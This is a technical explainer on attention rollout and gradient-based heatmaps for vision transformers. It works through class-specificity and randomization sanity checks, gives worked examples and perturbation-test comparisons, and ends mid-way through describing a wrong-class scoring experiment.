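# Class specificity and randomization sanity checks for vision transformer attention maps

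## What attention rollout computes and what the two checks ask

Attention rollout is a method for explaining the output of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer's attention weights are numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of every other part. Rollout multiplies these weights through the network's layers to get one score for each part of the input. For a vision transformer that classifies images, the scores form a heatmap over the image, and people commonly take the bright areas to be the parts the prediction depends on.

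That reading needs support, since a heatmap can look convincing whatever the model did. Two checks that take little compute can help assess it. One tests whether the heatmap changes when it has to explain a different class, and the other tests whether it changes when random weights replace the model's trained ones. What a change means depends on how the heatmap is computed.

### How a vision transformer classifies an image

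*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the transformer from language processing, almost unchanged, to pieces of images instead of words. The model cuts an image into square patches that do not overlap. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196, in a 14 × 14 grid. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the base-sized model), and the model adds a learned vector encoding the patch's position in the grid to produce a patch token. The model also places an extra token, written [CLS], in front of the patch tokens. Its starting vector is the same for every image, so it can only get information about the image from the patch tokens, through attention.

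The 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base model. Each layer starts with attention, computing three shorter vectors from every token, called the query, key and value. To determine how much token i draws on token j, the layer takes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. A softmax then converts the results for token i into positive weights that sum to one, which form row i of the attention matrix A. Token i receives the sum of all the value vectors, weighted by this row. Every layer of the base model runs 12 copies of this computation in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own learned queries, keys and values and its own 197 × 197 attention matrix. Another learned projection then merges the heads' outputs.

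A residual connection adds the merged output to the token's old vector, which lets the token's earlier content carry forward. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and a second residual connection adds the result to the token's vector. Tokens exchange information only in the attention step.

After the last layer, the classifier head takes only the final [CLS] vector as input. In a fine-tuned model, the head is a single linear layer with one set of weights per class. Its output for each class is that class's logit, the score before a softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead of using a [CLS] token works about equally well, but the heatmaps discussed here start from the [CLS] token, so they require a model that has one.

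### From attention weights to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap, the raw attention map, comes from a single layer, usually the last. To make it, one averages the attention matrices of the heads, keeps the [CLS] row, drops the entry for [CLS], arranges the remaining 196 weights in the 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Its weakness is that by the last layer a patch token no longer represents only its own patch. Eleven earlier layers have mixed in information from all over the image, so a high weight on the token may really be a high weight on another part of the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, encountered this problem in language models. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and in their examples the raw weights were almost uniform above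 the third layer. To address this, they proposed rollout, which traces the weights back to the input layer by layer.

Write A₁ for the head-averaged attention matrix of the layer nearest the input, A_L for that of the last layer, and I for the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rollout is then

$$\hat A_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1 .$$

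The [CLS] row of R, without its own [CLS] entry, becomes the heatmap, by the same reshaping and enlarging as before.

The identity matrix represents the residual connection. If a layer turns the token vectors V into V + AV, it multiplies them by A + I. Each row of A + I sums to two, so halving the matrix makes each row sum to one. Multiplying non-negative matrices whose rows sum to one preserves both properties, so the entries in the [CLS] row of R are shares that add up to one. Multiplying the weights along each path from the [CLS] token in the last layer to a given input patch, then adding these products, gives that patch's share.

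Two layers and three tokens are enough to see this at work. Let the tokens be [CLS], patch 1 and patch 2, in that order, and let the head-averaged matrices be

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.1&0.1&0.8\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.5&0.3\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing each with the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0.05&0.55&0.4\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.25&0.15\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

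The [CLS] row of the product Â₂Â₁ needs only the top row of Â₂, multiplied into the columns of Â₁:

- [CLS]: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.38
- patch 1: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.205
- patch 2: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.415

The raw attention map of the last layer gives more weight to patch 1 than to patch 2 (0.5 versus 0.3), while rollout gives more weight to patch 2 (0.415 versus 0.205). The middle term in the last line helps explain the reversal. The patch 1 token had already taken in much of patch 2 in the first layer, so rollout counts part of the second layer's attention to patch 1 towards patch 2.

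Some authors write the layer matrix as I + A, without the halves. This doubles every entry in each layer's matrix, so the product over L layers is 2^L times as large. In the example, the row becomes 1.52, 0.82 and 1.66, four times the values above. For 12 layers, the factor is 4,096. The factor is the same for every patch, so scaling the heatmap to a fixed range for display removes it, and both versions give the same picture.

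A difference in layer numbering can cause a bigger error. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses the I + A version and numbers blocks (its word for layers) from the output, so block 1 is the last layer. Its formula multiplies block 1 by block 2 and so on up to block B. This is the same product as in the formula above, with the last layer on the left, although the order looks reversed. Anyone who copies the formula but counts from the input multiplies the layers in the wrong order. In the example, this gives patch 1 a score of 0.32 and patch 2 a score of 0.28, so the wrong patch ranks first.

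Even when its terms are multiplied in the right order, the formula leaves out much of what a layer does, including the value vectors, the projection that merges the heads and the feed-forward networks. By convention, it gives equal weight to the attention output and the vector it is added to, though in a real layer one may be much larger than the other. Averaging treats all heads alike, so a patch with a weight of 0.6 in one head and almost none in the other eleven ends up with about 0.05. Because no entry is negative, rollout cannot show that a patch counted against a class, as Chefer and colleagues point out. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) write in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that this averaging and multiplying "is not what the model computes during inference".

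Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because they had made many simplifying assumptions, and their evidence was mixed. For the verb task, they blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. Rollout from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. For a pretrained sentence sentiment classifier, they used gradients with respect to the input for comparison instead, and the correlations were very weak, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

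Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless soon applied rollout to images, in the paper that introduced the vision transformer, and concluded from the maps that the model attends to regions relevant for the classification. Rollout is still in use. Jia and colleagues apply it to a classifier of semiconductor wafer defects. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, apply it to a classifier of bird species, alongside gradient-weighted rollout, which first multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the target class's logit. PyHealth, a software library for models of patient records, offers the version with the halves as a standard baseline.

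### Faithfulness and plausibility

Dosovitskiy and colleagues judged their maps by whether the highlighted regions made sense for the label. This is a test of plausibility, which is how well a heatmap agrees with what a person would point to. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to produce its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the two should be kept separate, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree because any explanation is a simplification and will be wrong on some inputs.

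Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize boats by the water around them, because nearly every boat in its training pictures was afloat. A heatmap that highlights the water is faithful, though it will look like a mistake to most viewers. A heatmap that highlights the hull is plausible but unfaithful, and someone who trusts it will wrongly expect the model to recognize a boat on a trailer.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise rule out human-provided labels, because these record what a model should use rather than what it does use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

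### The two checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes such tests in terms of invariances. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that do not affect its output. If a method is invariant to something that matters for a task, we can reject it for that task without knowing the model's true reasoning. Both checks look for this kind of invariance.

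The class-specificity check tests whether the heatmap changes with the target class, which is the class the heatmap has to explain and need not be the one the model predicted. The check keeps the image and the model fixed and computes a map for each of two classes. A method passes, and is called class-specific, if the maps differ in the way the evidence for the two classes differs. It fails, and is called class-agnostic, if the maps are the same or nearly the same even though the evidence differs. For example, if a picture shows a dog and a cat, and the model bases its "dog" logit on the dog and its "cat" logit on the cat, changing the target from "dog" to "cat" should move the heat from the dog to the cat. The choice of image matters because a model may score two similar bird species from the same few patches of beak, in which case a faithful map would barely change.

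*When Explanations Lie* (2019) applied a check of this kind to heatmap methods for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. It measured how alike two maps are with the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. One group of methods scored very close to 1 whichever logit they had to explain, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. A low score isn't enough to pass, because a method that added a random pattern for each class would also score low and explain nothing. A program can measure whether two maps differ, but a person usually has to judge whether they differ in the right way, so the check again depends partly on plausibility.

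Kibria and Lafond defend class-agnostic maps for their bird pictures by arguing that each picture contains a single labelled object, so a map can still indicate where the model focuses. That is reasonable, but a classifier of 200 species computes 200 logits for one bird, and a map that is the same for all 200 logits cannot show why one species scored higher than another.

The randomization test, from Adebayo and colleagues, checks whether the heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomized. It keeps the image and architecture fixed and compares the trained model's map with the map produced after random weights replace the trained ones, either all at once or layer by layer. A method passes if the two maps differ substantially. If they are alike, the map cannot depend on what the model learned. There is no agreed threshold for a substantial difference, and the result can depend on the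 similarity measure.

The test is useful because a heatmap can easily look good. Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of several heatmap methods with that of an edge detector, a simple procedure that marks sharp changes of brightness without a trained model or training data, and the images were strikingly similar. An edge detector would fail both checks. A method can also pass the randomization check but fail the class-specificity check, if its maps depend on trained weights throughout the network but are identical for every target class.

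## Why plain rollout gives the same map for every class

For rollout, the class-specificity check needs no experiment. The formula uses only the model's attention matrices, and the classes first appear after the last of these, so the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical on every image.

### The invariance

Fix a trained model and an image x. The image and the model's weights determine the attention matrices of the first layer. That layer's output determines the attention matrices of the second layer, and so on up to layer L. By the time the final [CLS] vector z(x) leaves the last layer, every attention matrix has its value. Only then does the classifier head compute a logit for each class c:

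$$y_c = w_c \cdot z(x) + b_c ,$$

where w_c is the head's weight vector for class c and b_c is a constant. Rollout is a product of the attention matrices, each mixed with the identity matrix, and the class c does not occur in it. Changing the target from "dog" to "cat" changes which of the head's outputs one reads, and this has no effect on any matrix in the product. Rollout is therefore the same for both targets, entry by entry, as Chefer and colleagues also observed.

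The proof relies only on the fact that rollout depends on nothing except the attention matrices. It therefore also covers the raw attention map, rollout computed separately for each head, and any smoothing or thresholding of these maps. It also covers attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout. Attention flow treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input to the [CLS] token.

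Rollout maps differ between a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat because the images differ. Training on class labels can also shape the attention weights, so a map may highlight the dog because the model learned to recognize dogs. But for a given image, the map is the same whichever class one chooses as the target.

In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) used a model whose attention maps do not depend on its classes. They took a vision transformer that others had trained without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on top, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Because the transformer was frozen, its attention maps were fixed before the classifier was trained, and training a different classifier on it would leave them unchanged.

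### What else the formula leaves out

Rollout leaves out the class, the value vectors and the feed-forward networks (also called MLP layers). The value vectors and feed-forward networks can still affect the map indirectly, by changing the tokens from which later layers compute their attention, but those in the last layer can't because no attention layers follow.

Chefer and colleagues note that because rollout has no negative entries, positive and negative contributions can also add up to a high score when they should cancel. Suppose the [CLS] token gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two patches with opposite value vectors, v and −v. The vectors sum to zero, so the two patches add nothing to the [CLS] vector, yet each gets half the attention.

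### A dog patch and a cat patch

A model with one attention step and two patches is enough to show why plain rollout gives every class the same map and how a gradient can fix this. For simplicity, the model has no residual connection or feed-forward network. The [CLS] token attends 0.6 to a patch showing a dog and 0.4 to a patch showing a cat. The value vectors are (1, 0) for the dog patch and (0, 1) for the cat patch. The classification head's weights are (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "cat".

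The [CLS] vector is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4). The "dog" logit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the "cat" logit is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the model predicts "dog". The attention map is (0.6, 0.4) for both classes. It gives the cat patch a substantial positive score as an explanation of "dog", although that patch lowered the "dog" logit. It also ranks the dog patch first as an explanation of "cat", although that patch is evidence against "cat".

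The gradient of a logit with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the logit changes as that weight alone increases. In this model, it is the dot product of the patch's value vector and the class's weights. Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight gives the patch's contribution to the logit.

| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, for either class | 0.6 | 0.4 |
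| Gradient of the "dog" logit | 1 | −1 |
| Attention × gradient, "dog" | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Positive part, "dog" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | −1 | 1 |
| Attention × gradient, "cat" | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Positive part, "cat" | 0 | 0.4 |

The maps are now (0.6, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.4) for "cat". Before the negative values are set to zero, the products for each class add up to its logit (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for "dog"). The match is exact because the logit in this model is a weighted sum of the attention weights. A real vision transformer has nonlinear steps between the attention and the logit, so the product is only an estimate based on the local slope.

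Writing a_i for the attention to patch i and v_i for its value vector, the signed score is

$$a_i \,(v_i \cdot w_c).$$

Only the factor in brackets depends on the class. Most of the methods below are versions of this product that differ in how they compute that factor and how many layers they include.

### Where later methods let the class in

**Gradient-weighted rollout.** Abnar and Zuidema ended their paper by suggesting that a new method could use gradients to adjust the attention weights. Gradient-weighted rollout does this in every layer. One runs the model on the image and stores the attention matrix of each head, A_{ℓ,h}. One then chooses a target class c and computes the gradient of its logit with respect to every stored weight. This is the only step that involves the class. In the version that Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers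 Improves Robustness*, describe, the next step is to multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the H heads:

$$\bar A_\ell = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{\ell,h}} \odot A_{\ell,h}\right)^{+} .$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means keeping only positive values. The method starts with R equal to the identity matrix and replaces R with R + Ā_ℓR at each layer ℓ, from the input upwards. The result is (I + Ā_L)⋯(I + Ā_1), which has the same form as rollout but with a class-dependent matrix in each layer.

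Removing negative values before averaging can give a patch a positive score even when its products cancel in the logit. For example, in a layer with two heads, a patch with a product of 0.5 in one head and −0.5 in the other gets a score of 0.25. The map also can't show evidence against a class, so it fixes only part of rollout's problem with signs.

Chefer and colleagues multiplied the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. Their method assigns a score of 1 to the target class and 0 to all others at the output, then passes these scores back through the network. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to input times weight, ignoring negative products, so the total score stays the same.

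Residual connections complicate this, because they add two vectors whose entries can have opposite signs. If 100 and −99 add up to 1, a proportional split of a relevance of 1 gives scores of 100 and −99. The total is right but the parts are huge. The method therefore rescales the two shares, both here and where attention multiplies two matrices. With R^{(n_b)} for the relevance of the attention weights in block b, the full formula is

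$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(n_b)}\right)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\,\bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(B)} ,$$

where 𝔼_h is the average over heads, ∇A^{(b)} is the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention weights, and block 1 is the last layer. The [CLS] row of C provides the heatmap.

Here the class affects the map through both the starting scores and the gradient. The gradient probably contributes most of the class separation, since Chefer and colleagues found that earlier ways of propagating relevance gave nearly the same map for different classes. When they replaced the gradient with the attention weights, their method's pixel accuracy against human-drawn object masks fell only from 79.70% to 77.66%. However, that test does not compare maps for two classes, so it does not measure how much class separation the gradient adds.

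**Class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM).** Brocki and colleagues used only the last transformer layer and the classifier. If T_i is the token for patch i as it enters the last attention step, after normalization, and T_ij is its j-th number, the score is

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial T_{ij}} .$$

This estimates the token's contribution to the logit and keeps its sign, so a patch can count against a class.

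The formula contains no attention weights, but Brocki and colleagues observed that patches with zero attention always scored zero. They argued that the score is essentially attention times a class-dependent factor, as in the dog-and-cat example. To reach this conclusion, they had to drop a term for the token's effect on the attention weights, and they said they had no theoretical reason why it should vanish.

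The derivative of the softmax explains the zeros without that assumption. For a single head, leaving out constant offsets,

$$S_{i,c} = a_i\left[\,v_i\cdot g_c + s_i\,(v_i-\bar v)\cdot g_c\,\right],$$

where g_c is the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output, s_i is the scaled query–key product before the softmax, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors. The extra term need not vanish, but it too is multiplied by a_i. Zero attention therefore always gives a zero score.

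CDAM avoids multiplying matrices across layers, but it does not trace information back to the input. A high score may therefore belong partly to another region of the image, as with the raw attention map. For this reason, Brocki and colleagues present CDAM as an explanation of the classifier and the last layer, not of the whole network.

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) proposed RFEM, a class-agnostic, filtered version of rollout, and a class-specific variant called RFEM-Class. The variant multiplies each head's attention by its gradient for the target class and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers separately for each head, so head 1 of one layer combines only with head 1 of the next. In each head's product, entries at least K standard deviations above the mean become 1 and all others become 0, for a user-chosen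 K. The final map is a sum over heads, with each head weighted by its largest value before filtering.

Keeping the heads separate prevents averaging from hiding a strong head. However, heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. Abnar and Zuidema warned that an analysis of single heads has to account for this mixing. The formula also keeps negative products when it multiplies the layers, so a path with negative values in two layers gets a positive score.

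**Contrastive maps.** A map for "dog" shows what raised the "dog" logit, including features that raised the "cat" logit just as much. Contrastive methods subtract the maps of the other classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested a method of this kind that Wang and Wang published in 2022. If φ_t is the ordinary map for target class t, the contrastive map is

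$$\phi_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{y_k}} ,$$

so the strongest rivals count most. In the dog-and-cat example there is only one rival, with α = 1. Subtracting the signed map for "cat" from the one for "dog" gives (1.2, −0.8), and the contrastive map for "cat" is exactly the opposite.

There is a shortcut that avoids computing a map for every class. The gradient of the target's probability p_t is

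$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\nabla y_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla y_s\right],$$

so starting from the probability instead of the logit already includes the subtraction, up to a common factor. This carries over to any method whose map is proportional to the gradient. Setting negative values to zero breaks the proportionality, so Eriksson and colleagues removed that step when they applied the idea to gradient-weighted rollout. Multiplying across layers breaks it too, so their final map is not exactly a difference between single-class maps, although each layer's gradient is.

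One test of the contrastive version of gradient-weighted rollout used a vision transformer fine-tuned on photographs of 101 kinds of food. In one picture, ordinary gradient-weighted rollout highlighted noodles for one class and rice for another, and the contrastive version showed more detail. In a second picture, one class dominated, many others had probabilities of around 0.05, and the two versions looked similar. These are a few chosen pictures, not measurements, but the second result makes sense because the maps subtracted for many low-probability classes can largely cancel one another, leaving something close to the ordinary map.

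### Why the maps can still look alike

Adding the class to the formula lets the maps differ between classes, but they may still look alike. In the product a_i(v_i · w_c), the attention weights a_i are the same for every class, and they may vary much more from patch to patch than the class-dependent factor v_i · w_c does.

Suppose one patch has an attention weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. Let the class-dependent factors be 2 and 1 for "dog", and 1 and 2 for "cat", so the two classes favour opposite patches. Multiplying the weights by these factors gives the maps (1.8, 0.1) for "dog" and (0.9, 0.2) for "cat". Dividing each map by its largest value gives (1, 0.06) and (1, 0.22), so the same patch looks bright in both.

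That resemblance is correct, since the first patch did contribute most to both logits, but it hides how the classes differ. Subtracting "cat" from "dog" gives (0.9, −0.1), so the first patch favours "dog" and the second favours "cat".

Mixing between tokens strengthens the effect. If earlier layers have spread information so widely that all the patch tokens have similar value vectors, then v_i · w_c is nearly the same for every patch. Changing the class then scales the whole map without changing its pattern, and normalizing the map for display removes the difference in scale. Setting negative values to zero can also hide a real difference between classes. For example, contributions of (0.6, −0.4) to one class and (0.6, 0) to another then give the same map, even though the second patch counts against only the first class. The filter in RFEM-Class can also hide differences, because it discards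 how far an entry lies above the threshold.

Maps for different classes can also look alike without shared attention. Eriksson and colleagues examined a convolutional network that classifies birds, using methods that involve no transformer attention. The ordinary maps for the two most probable species looked much alike and differed mainly in intensity, perhaps because similar species share most of their evidence. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a given method separates classes well enough in practice.

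### The defence of a class-agnostic map

One can defend rollout as a map of which patches reach the [CLS] token, rather than an explanation of why one class beat another. Every logit comes from the same [CLS] vector, so a map of what went into that vector should be the same for all classes. Jia and colleagues take this position, describing rollout as an estimate of each token's contribution to the [CLS] pathway, whichever logit is highest. They ask whether it identifies the pixels the model uses for its own prediction.

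They tested this on images of semiconductor wafers with nine labels, including one for wafers with no defect. Their perturbation test sets pixels to zero in order of their heatmap ranking and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The area under this curve is small if the probability falls quickly, as it should when the ranking is faithful. A small vision transformer with rollout scored 0.211. Three other models scored between 0.432 and 0.525 with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients for the target class.

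Rollout can therefore find pixels that matter for a prediction, but the comparison gives it only limited support because the models differed as well as the heatmap methods. A fairer comparison uses RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the class probability changes. RISE scored about 0.1 on all four models, including the vision transformer, where it ranked the pixels better than rollout did. RISE has some advantage in this test because it also works by blanking out pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the four models reversed, so rollout's lead over Grad-CAM depends on how the pixels are removed.

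An attention map can also explain the predicted class well and fail for other classes. In the dog-and-cat example, the map ranks the dog patch first. Replacing that patch's value vector with zeros, while leaving the attention weights unchanged, lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.60 to 0.31, so the map explains the prediction well. The same change raises the probability of "cat" from 0.40 to 0.69, so the ranking fails badly for "cat". Testing only the predicted class would not reveal this failure. The problem is less visible in pictures with a single object, because most of what reaches the [CLS] token may then be evidence for the predicted class.

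The narrower claim, that rollout shows what reaches the [CLS] token, also depends on an assumption. Abnar and Zuidema treated each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes between two tokens, which ignores the value vectors. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing to the [CLS] token, while a patch with a small weight and a very long value vector may contribute a great deal. Taking the value vectors into account could make the map describe the flow of information better without class-specific gradients, and the map could still be class-agnostic.

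Even a perfect map of what reaches the [CLS] token would not show what the classifier uses. Suppose the value vectors had a third number that recorded the colour of the sky, and every class had a weight of zero for it. A patch of sky could then contribute heavily to the [CLS] vector without affecting any logit. The defence is reasonable if the heatmap is captioned only as a map of where attention leads. But such a map doesn't help an engineer whose model has classified a cat as a dog and who needs to know what evidence for "cat" the model found or missed.

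## How well transformer heatmaps separate classes when measured

Researchers mostly use perturbation tests to measure how well a vision transformer's heatmaps separate classes. These tests remove parts of an image and record how the model's output changes.

### The perturbation test

A heatmap ranks the N patches of an image from most to least important. Removing a patch means replacing its pixels with something uninformative, such as zeros or a blur. Let f_c be the model's output for class c. One curve tracks this output as patches disappear with the most important first (MIF), and the other tracks it with the least important first (LIF). If x_k is the image after the removal of k patches in the given order, the areas under the curves are

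$$A_{\text{MIF}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\!\left(x_k^{\text{MIF}}\right),\qquad A_{\text{LIF}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\!\left(x_k^{\text{LIF}}\right),\qquad F=A_{\text{LIF}}-A_{\text{MIF}} .$$

With a faithful ranking, the output falls quickly on the first curve and stays high on the second, so F is large. A random ranking has an F of zero on average. Reversing a ranking swaps the two areas and changes the sign of F.

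Suppose four patches add 3, 1, 0 and −2 to the "dog" logit, giving a total of 2, and a map ranks them in that order. Removing them from the top gives logits of −1, −2, −2 and 0, so A_MIF is −1.25. Removing them from the bottom gives 4, 4, 3 and 0, so A_LIF is 2.75 and F is 4. The logit rises at first when patches are removed from the bottom because the fourth patch had been lowering it.

To check class specificity, one computes maps of the same image for two classes and scores both against the same output. Identical maps must get the same score, but two very different maps that both rank patches at random will also score about the same, so equal scores do not prove that the maps are identical.

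### Predicted class versus true class

Chefer and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a base-sized vision transformer, using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They removed pixels instead of whole patches and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose true class has the highest logit. They calculated areas under the curve from 10% to 90% of pixels removed. They compared maps for the predicted and true classes, and expected class-specific methods to do better with the true class.

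All values in the table below are percentages. Higher is better for LIF, and lower is better for MIF. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the class's score back through every layer to the input, while partial LRP stops at the last attention layer.

| Method | LIF, predicted | LIF, true | MIF, predicted | MIF, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 53.10 | – | 20.05 | – |
| Raw attention map | 45.55 | – | 23.99 | – |
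| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 |

Rollout and the raw attention map have no true-class scores because their maps are the same for every class. Both forms of LRP start from the chosen class, yet their scores change by at most 0.01 points when that class changes. This is good evidence that partial LRP's maps are class-agnostic in practice, because its pixel ranking is informative (F is 50.49 − 19.64 = 30.85 points). Plain LRP, with an F of only 1.55 points, ranks pixels little better than chance, so its scores might hardly change even if its maps changed completely.

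Grad-CAM improves by 0.50 points in each direction, and Chefer and colleagues' method by 0.88 and 0.99 points. The gains are small partly because the predicted and true classes differ only on images that the model misclassifies. On all other images, the two maps are identical. If a model misclassifies one image in five, an overall gain of 0.88 points corresponds to a gain of 4.4 points on the misclassified images.

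Measuring accuracy weakens the comparison further. On a misclassified image, accuracy starts at zero and can rise only if removing pixels makes the model switch to the true class. In the LIF test, a true-class map can cause this switch if it leads to the removal of the pixels that misled the model. If the model never switches, accuracy stays at zero even for a map that separates the classes perfectly.

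Rollout's predicted-class scores are close to the best in the table and far better than Grad-CAM's, although Grad-CAM is class-specific. Ayyar and colleagues found a similarly narrow difference on photographs of Mexican buildings. They used the insertion metric, which adds parts of an image back in ranked order and gives better heatmaps a higher area under the curve. Rollout scored 0.848 and its class-agnostic variant RFEM scored 0.867, while the class-specific RFEM-Class scored 0.878. A class-specific method has little to separate in a photograph of one building. *When Explanations Lie* gives this as one reason researchers overlooked class-agnostic behaviour for so long, since standard test sets such as ImageNet mostly show one class of object per picture.

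Chefer and colleagues also show a few pictures that each contain two objects of different classes. Their own method highlighted each object in turn. Grad-CAM's maps also differed between the two classes, but Chefer and colleagues found them unconvincing. Every other method gave similar maps for both classes. These pictures are a more direct check than the table, but a few examples cannot show how often a method succeeds.

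### Images that contain two classes

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) ran the perturbation test on a larger set of such scenes. Its method, BiCAM (bidirectional class activation mapping), multiplies a softened version of the [CLS] token's attention to each patch by a class-dependent factor. This factor is the dot product of the patch's value vector and the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the [CLS] token's attention output. BiCAM sums the products over all heads in the last eight of 12 layers and keeps negative values, so its map can show evidence against a class.

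Su and Luo tested a base-sized vision transformer with 16 × 16-pixel patches. They set the 196 patches to zero one at a time and averaged F over five random seeds. The images came from ImageNet and from VOC 2012 and COCO 2017, two collections of everyday scenes with several labelled objects, from which they used two-class images. For comparison, they included rollout, Chefer and colleagues' method (which Su and Luo label "LRP") and AGCAM, which brings class gradients into the attention heads.

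| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AGCAM | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

Compared with ImageNet, Rollout's score is 45% lower on VOC and 33% lower on COCO, while all three class-specific methods score higher on both. Differences between the datasets may explain part of this, because the curves have very different levels. For example, Rollout's MIF area is 0.21 on ImageNet and 0.71 on VOC. Comparing methods on the same images avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. Rollout reaches 70% of BiCAM's score on ImageNet but only 32% on VOC and 41% on COCO, while Chefer and colleagues' method stays between 87% and 90% on all three.

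Most of rollout's deficit on VOC comes from MIF removal, where its area is 0.7142 compared with 0.4686 for BiCAM. The LIF areas are much closer, at 0.8623 for rollout and 0.9313 for BiCAM. Removing the patches that rollout ranks highest therefore affects the class prediction relatively little, as one would expect if many of them lie on the other object.

BiCAM beat every other method in paired significance tests on all three datasets. Its lead over rollout does not depend on combining many layers, since with only the last layer it scored 0.3499 on VOC, more than twice rollout's score. Su and Luo used eight layers, the number that gave the best agreement with human-drawn object outlines, rather than all 12, which would have given a higher F of 0.4746.

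Su and Luo do not state how many images this test used or how they chose the target class when an image contained two. That choice can greatly change rollout's score. If the probabilities of the two classes add up to one, as in the dog-and-cat example, a drop in one is an equal rise in the other, so a class-agnostic map like rollout's that scores F for one class scores −F for the other. Rollout would then average zero over both classes, but it could score well if the target were always the more probable class. The experiment shows that rollout does poorly in two-class scenes, but it does not measure how much any method's map changes with the class.

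### Scoring the map for the wrong class

To measure that change, Brocki and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet images with more than one labelled object, leaving out pairs of labels that refer to the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop". For each image, they computed maps for two of the labelled classes. They then blurred pixels in the order given by each map and recorded the logit of the same class both times.

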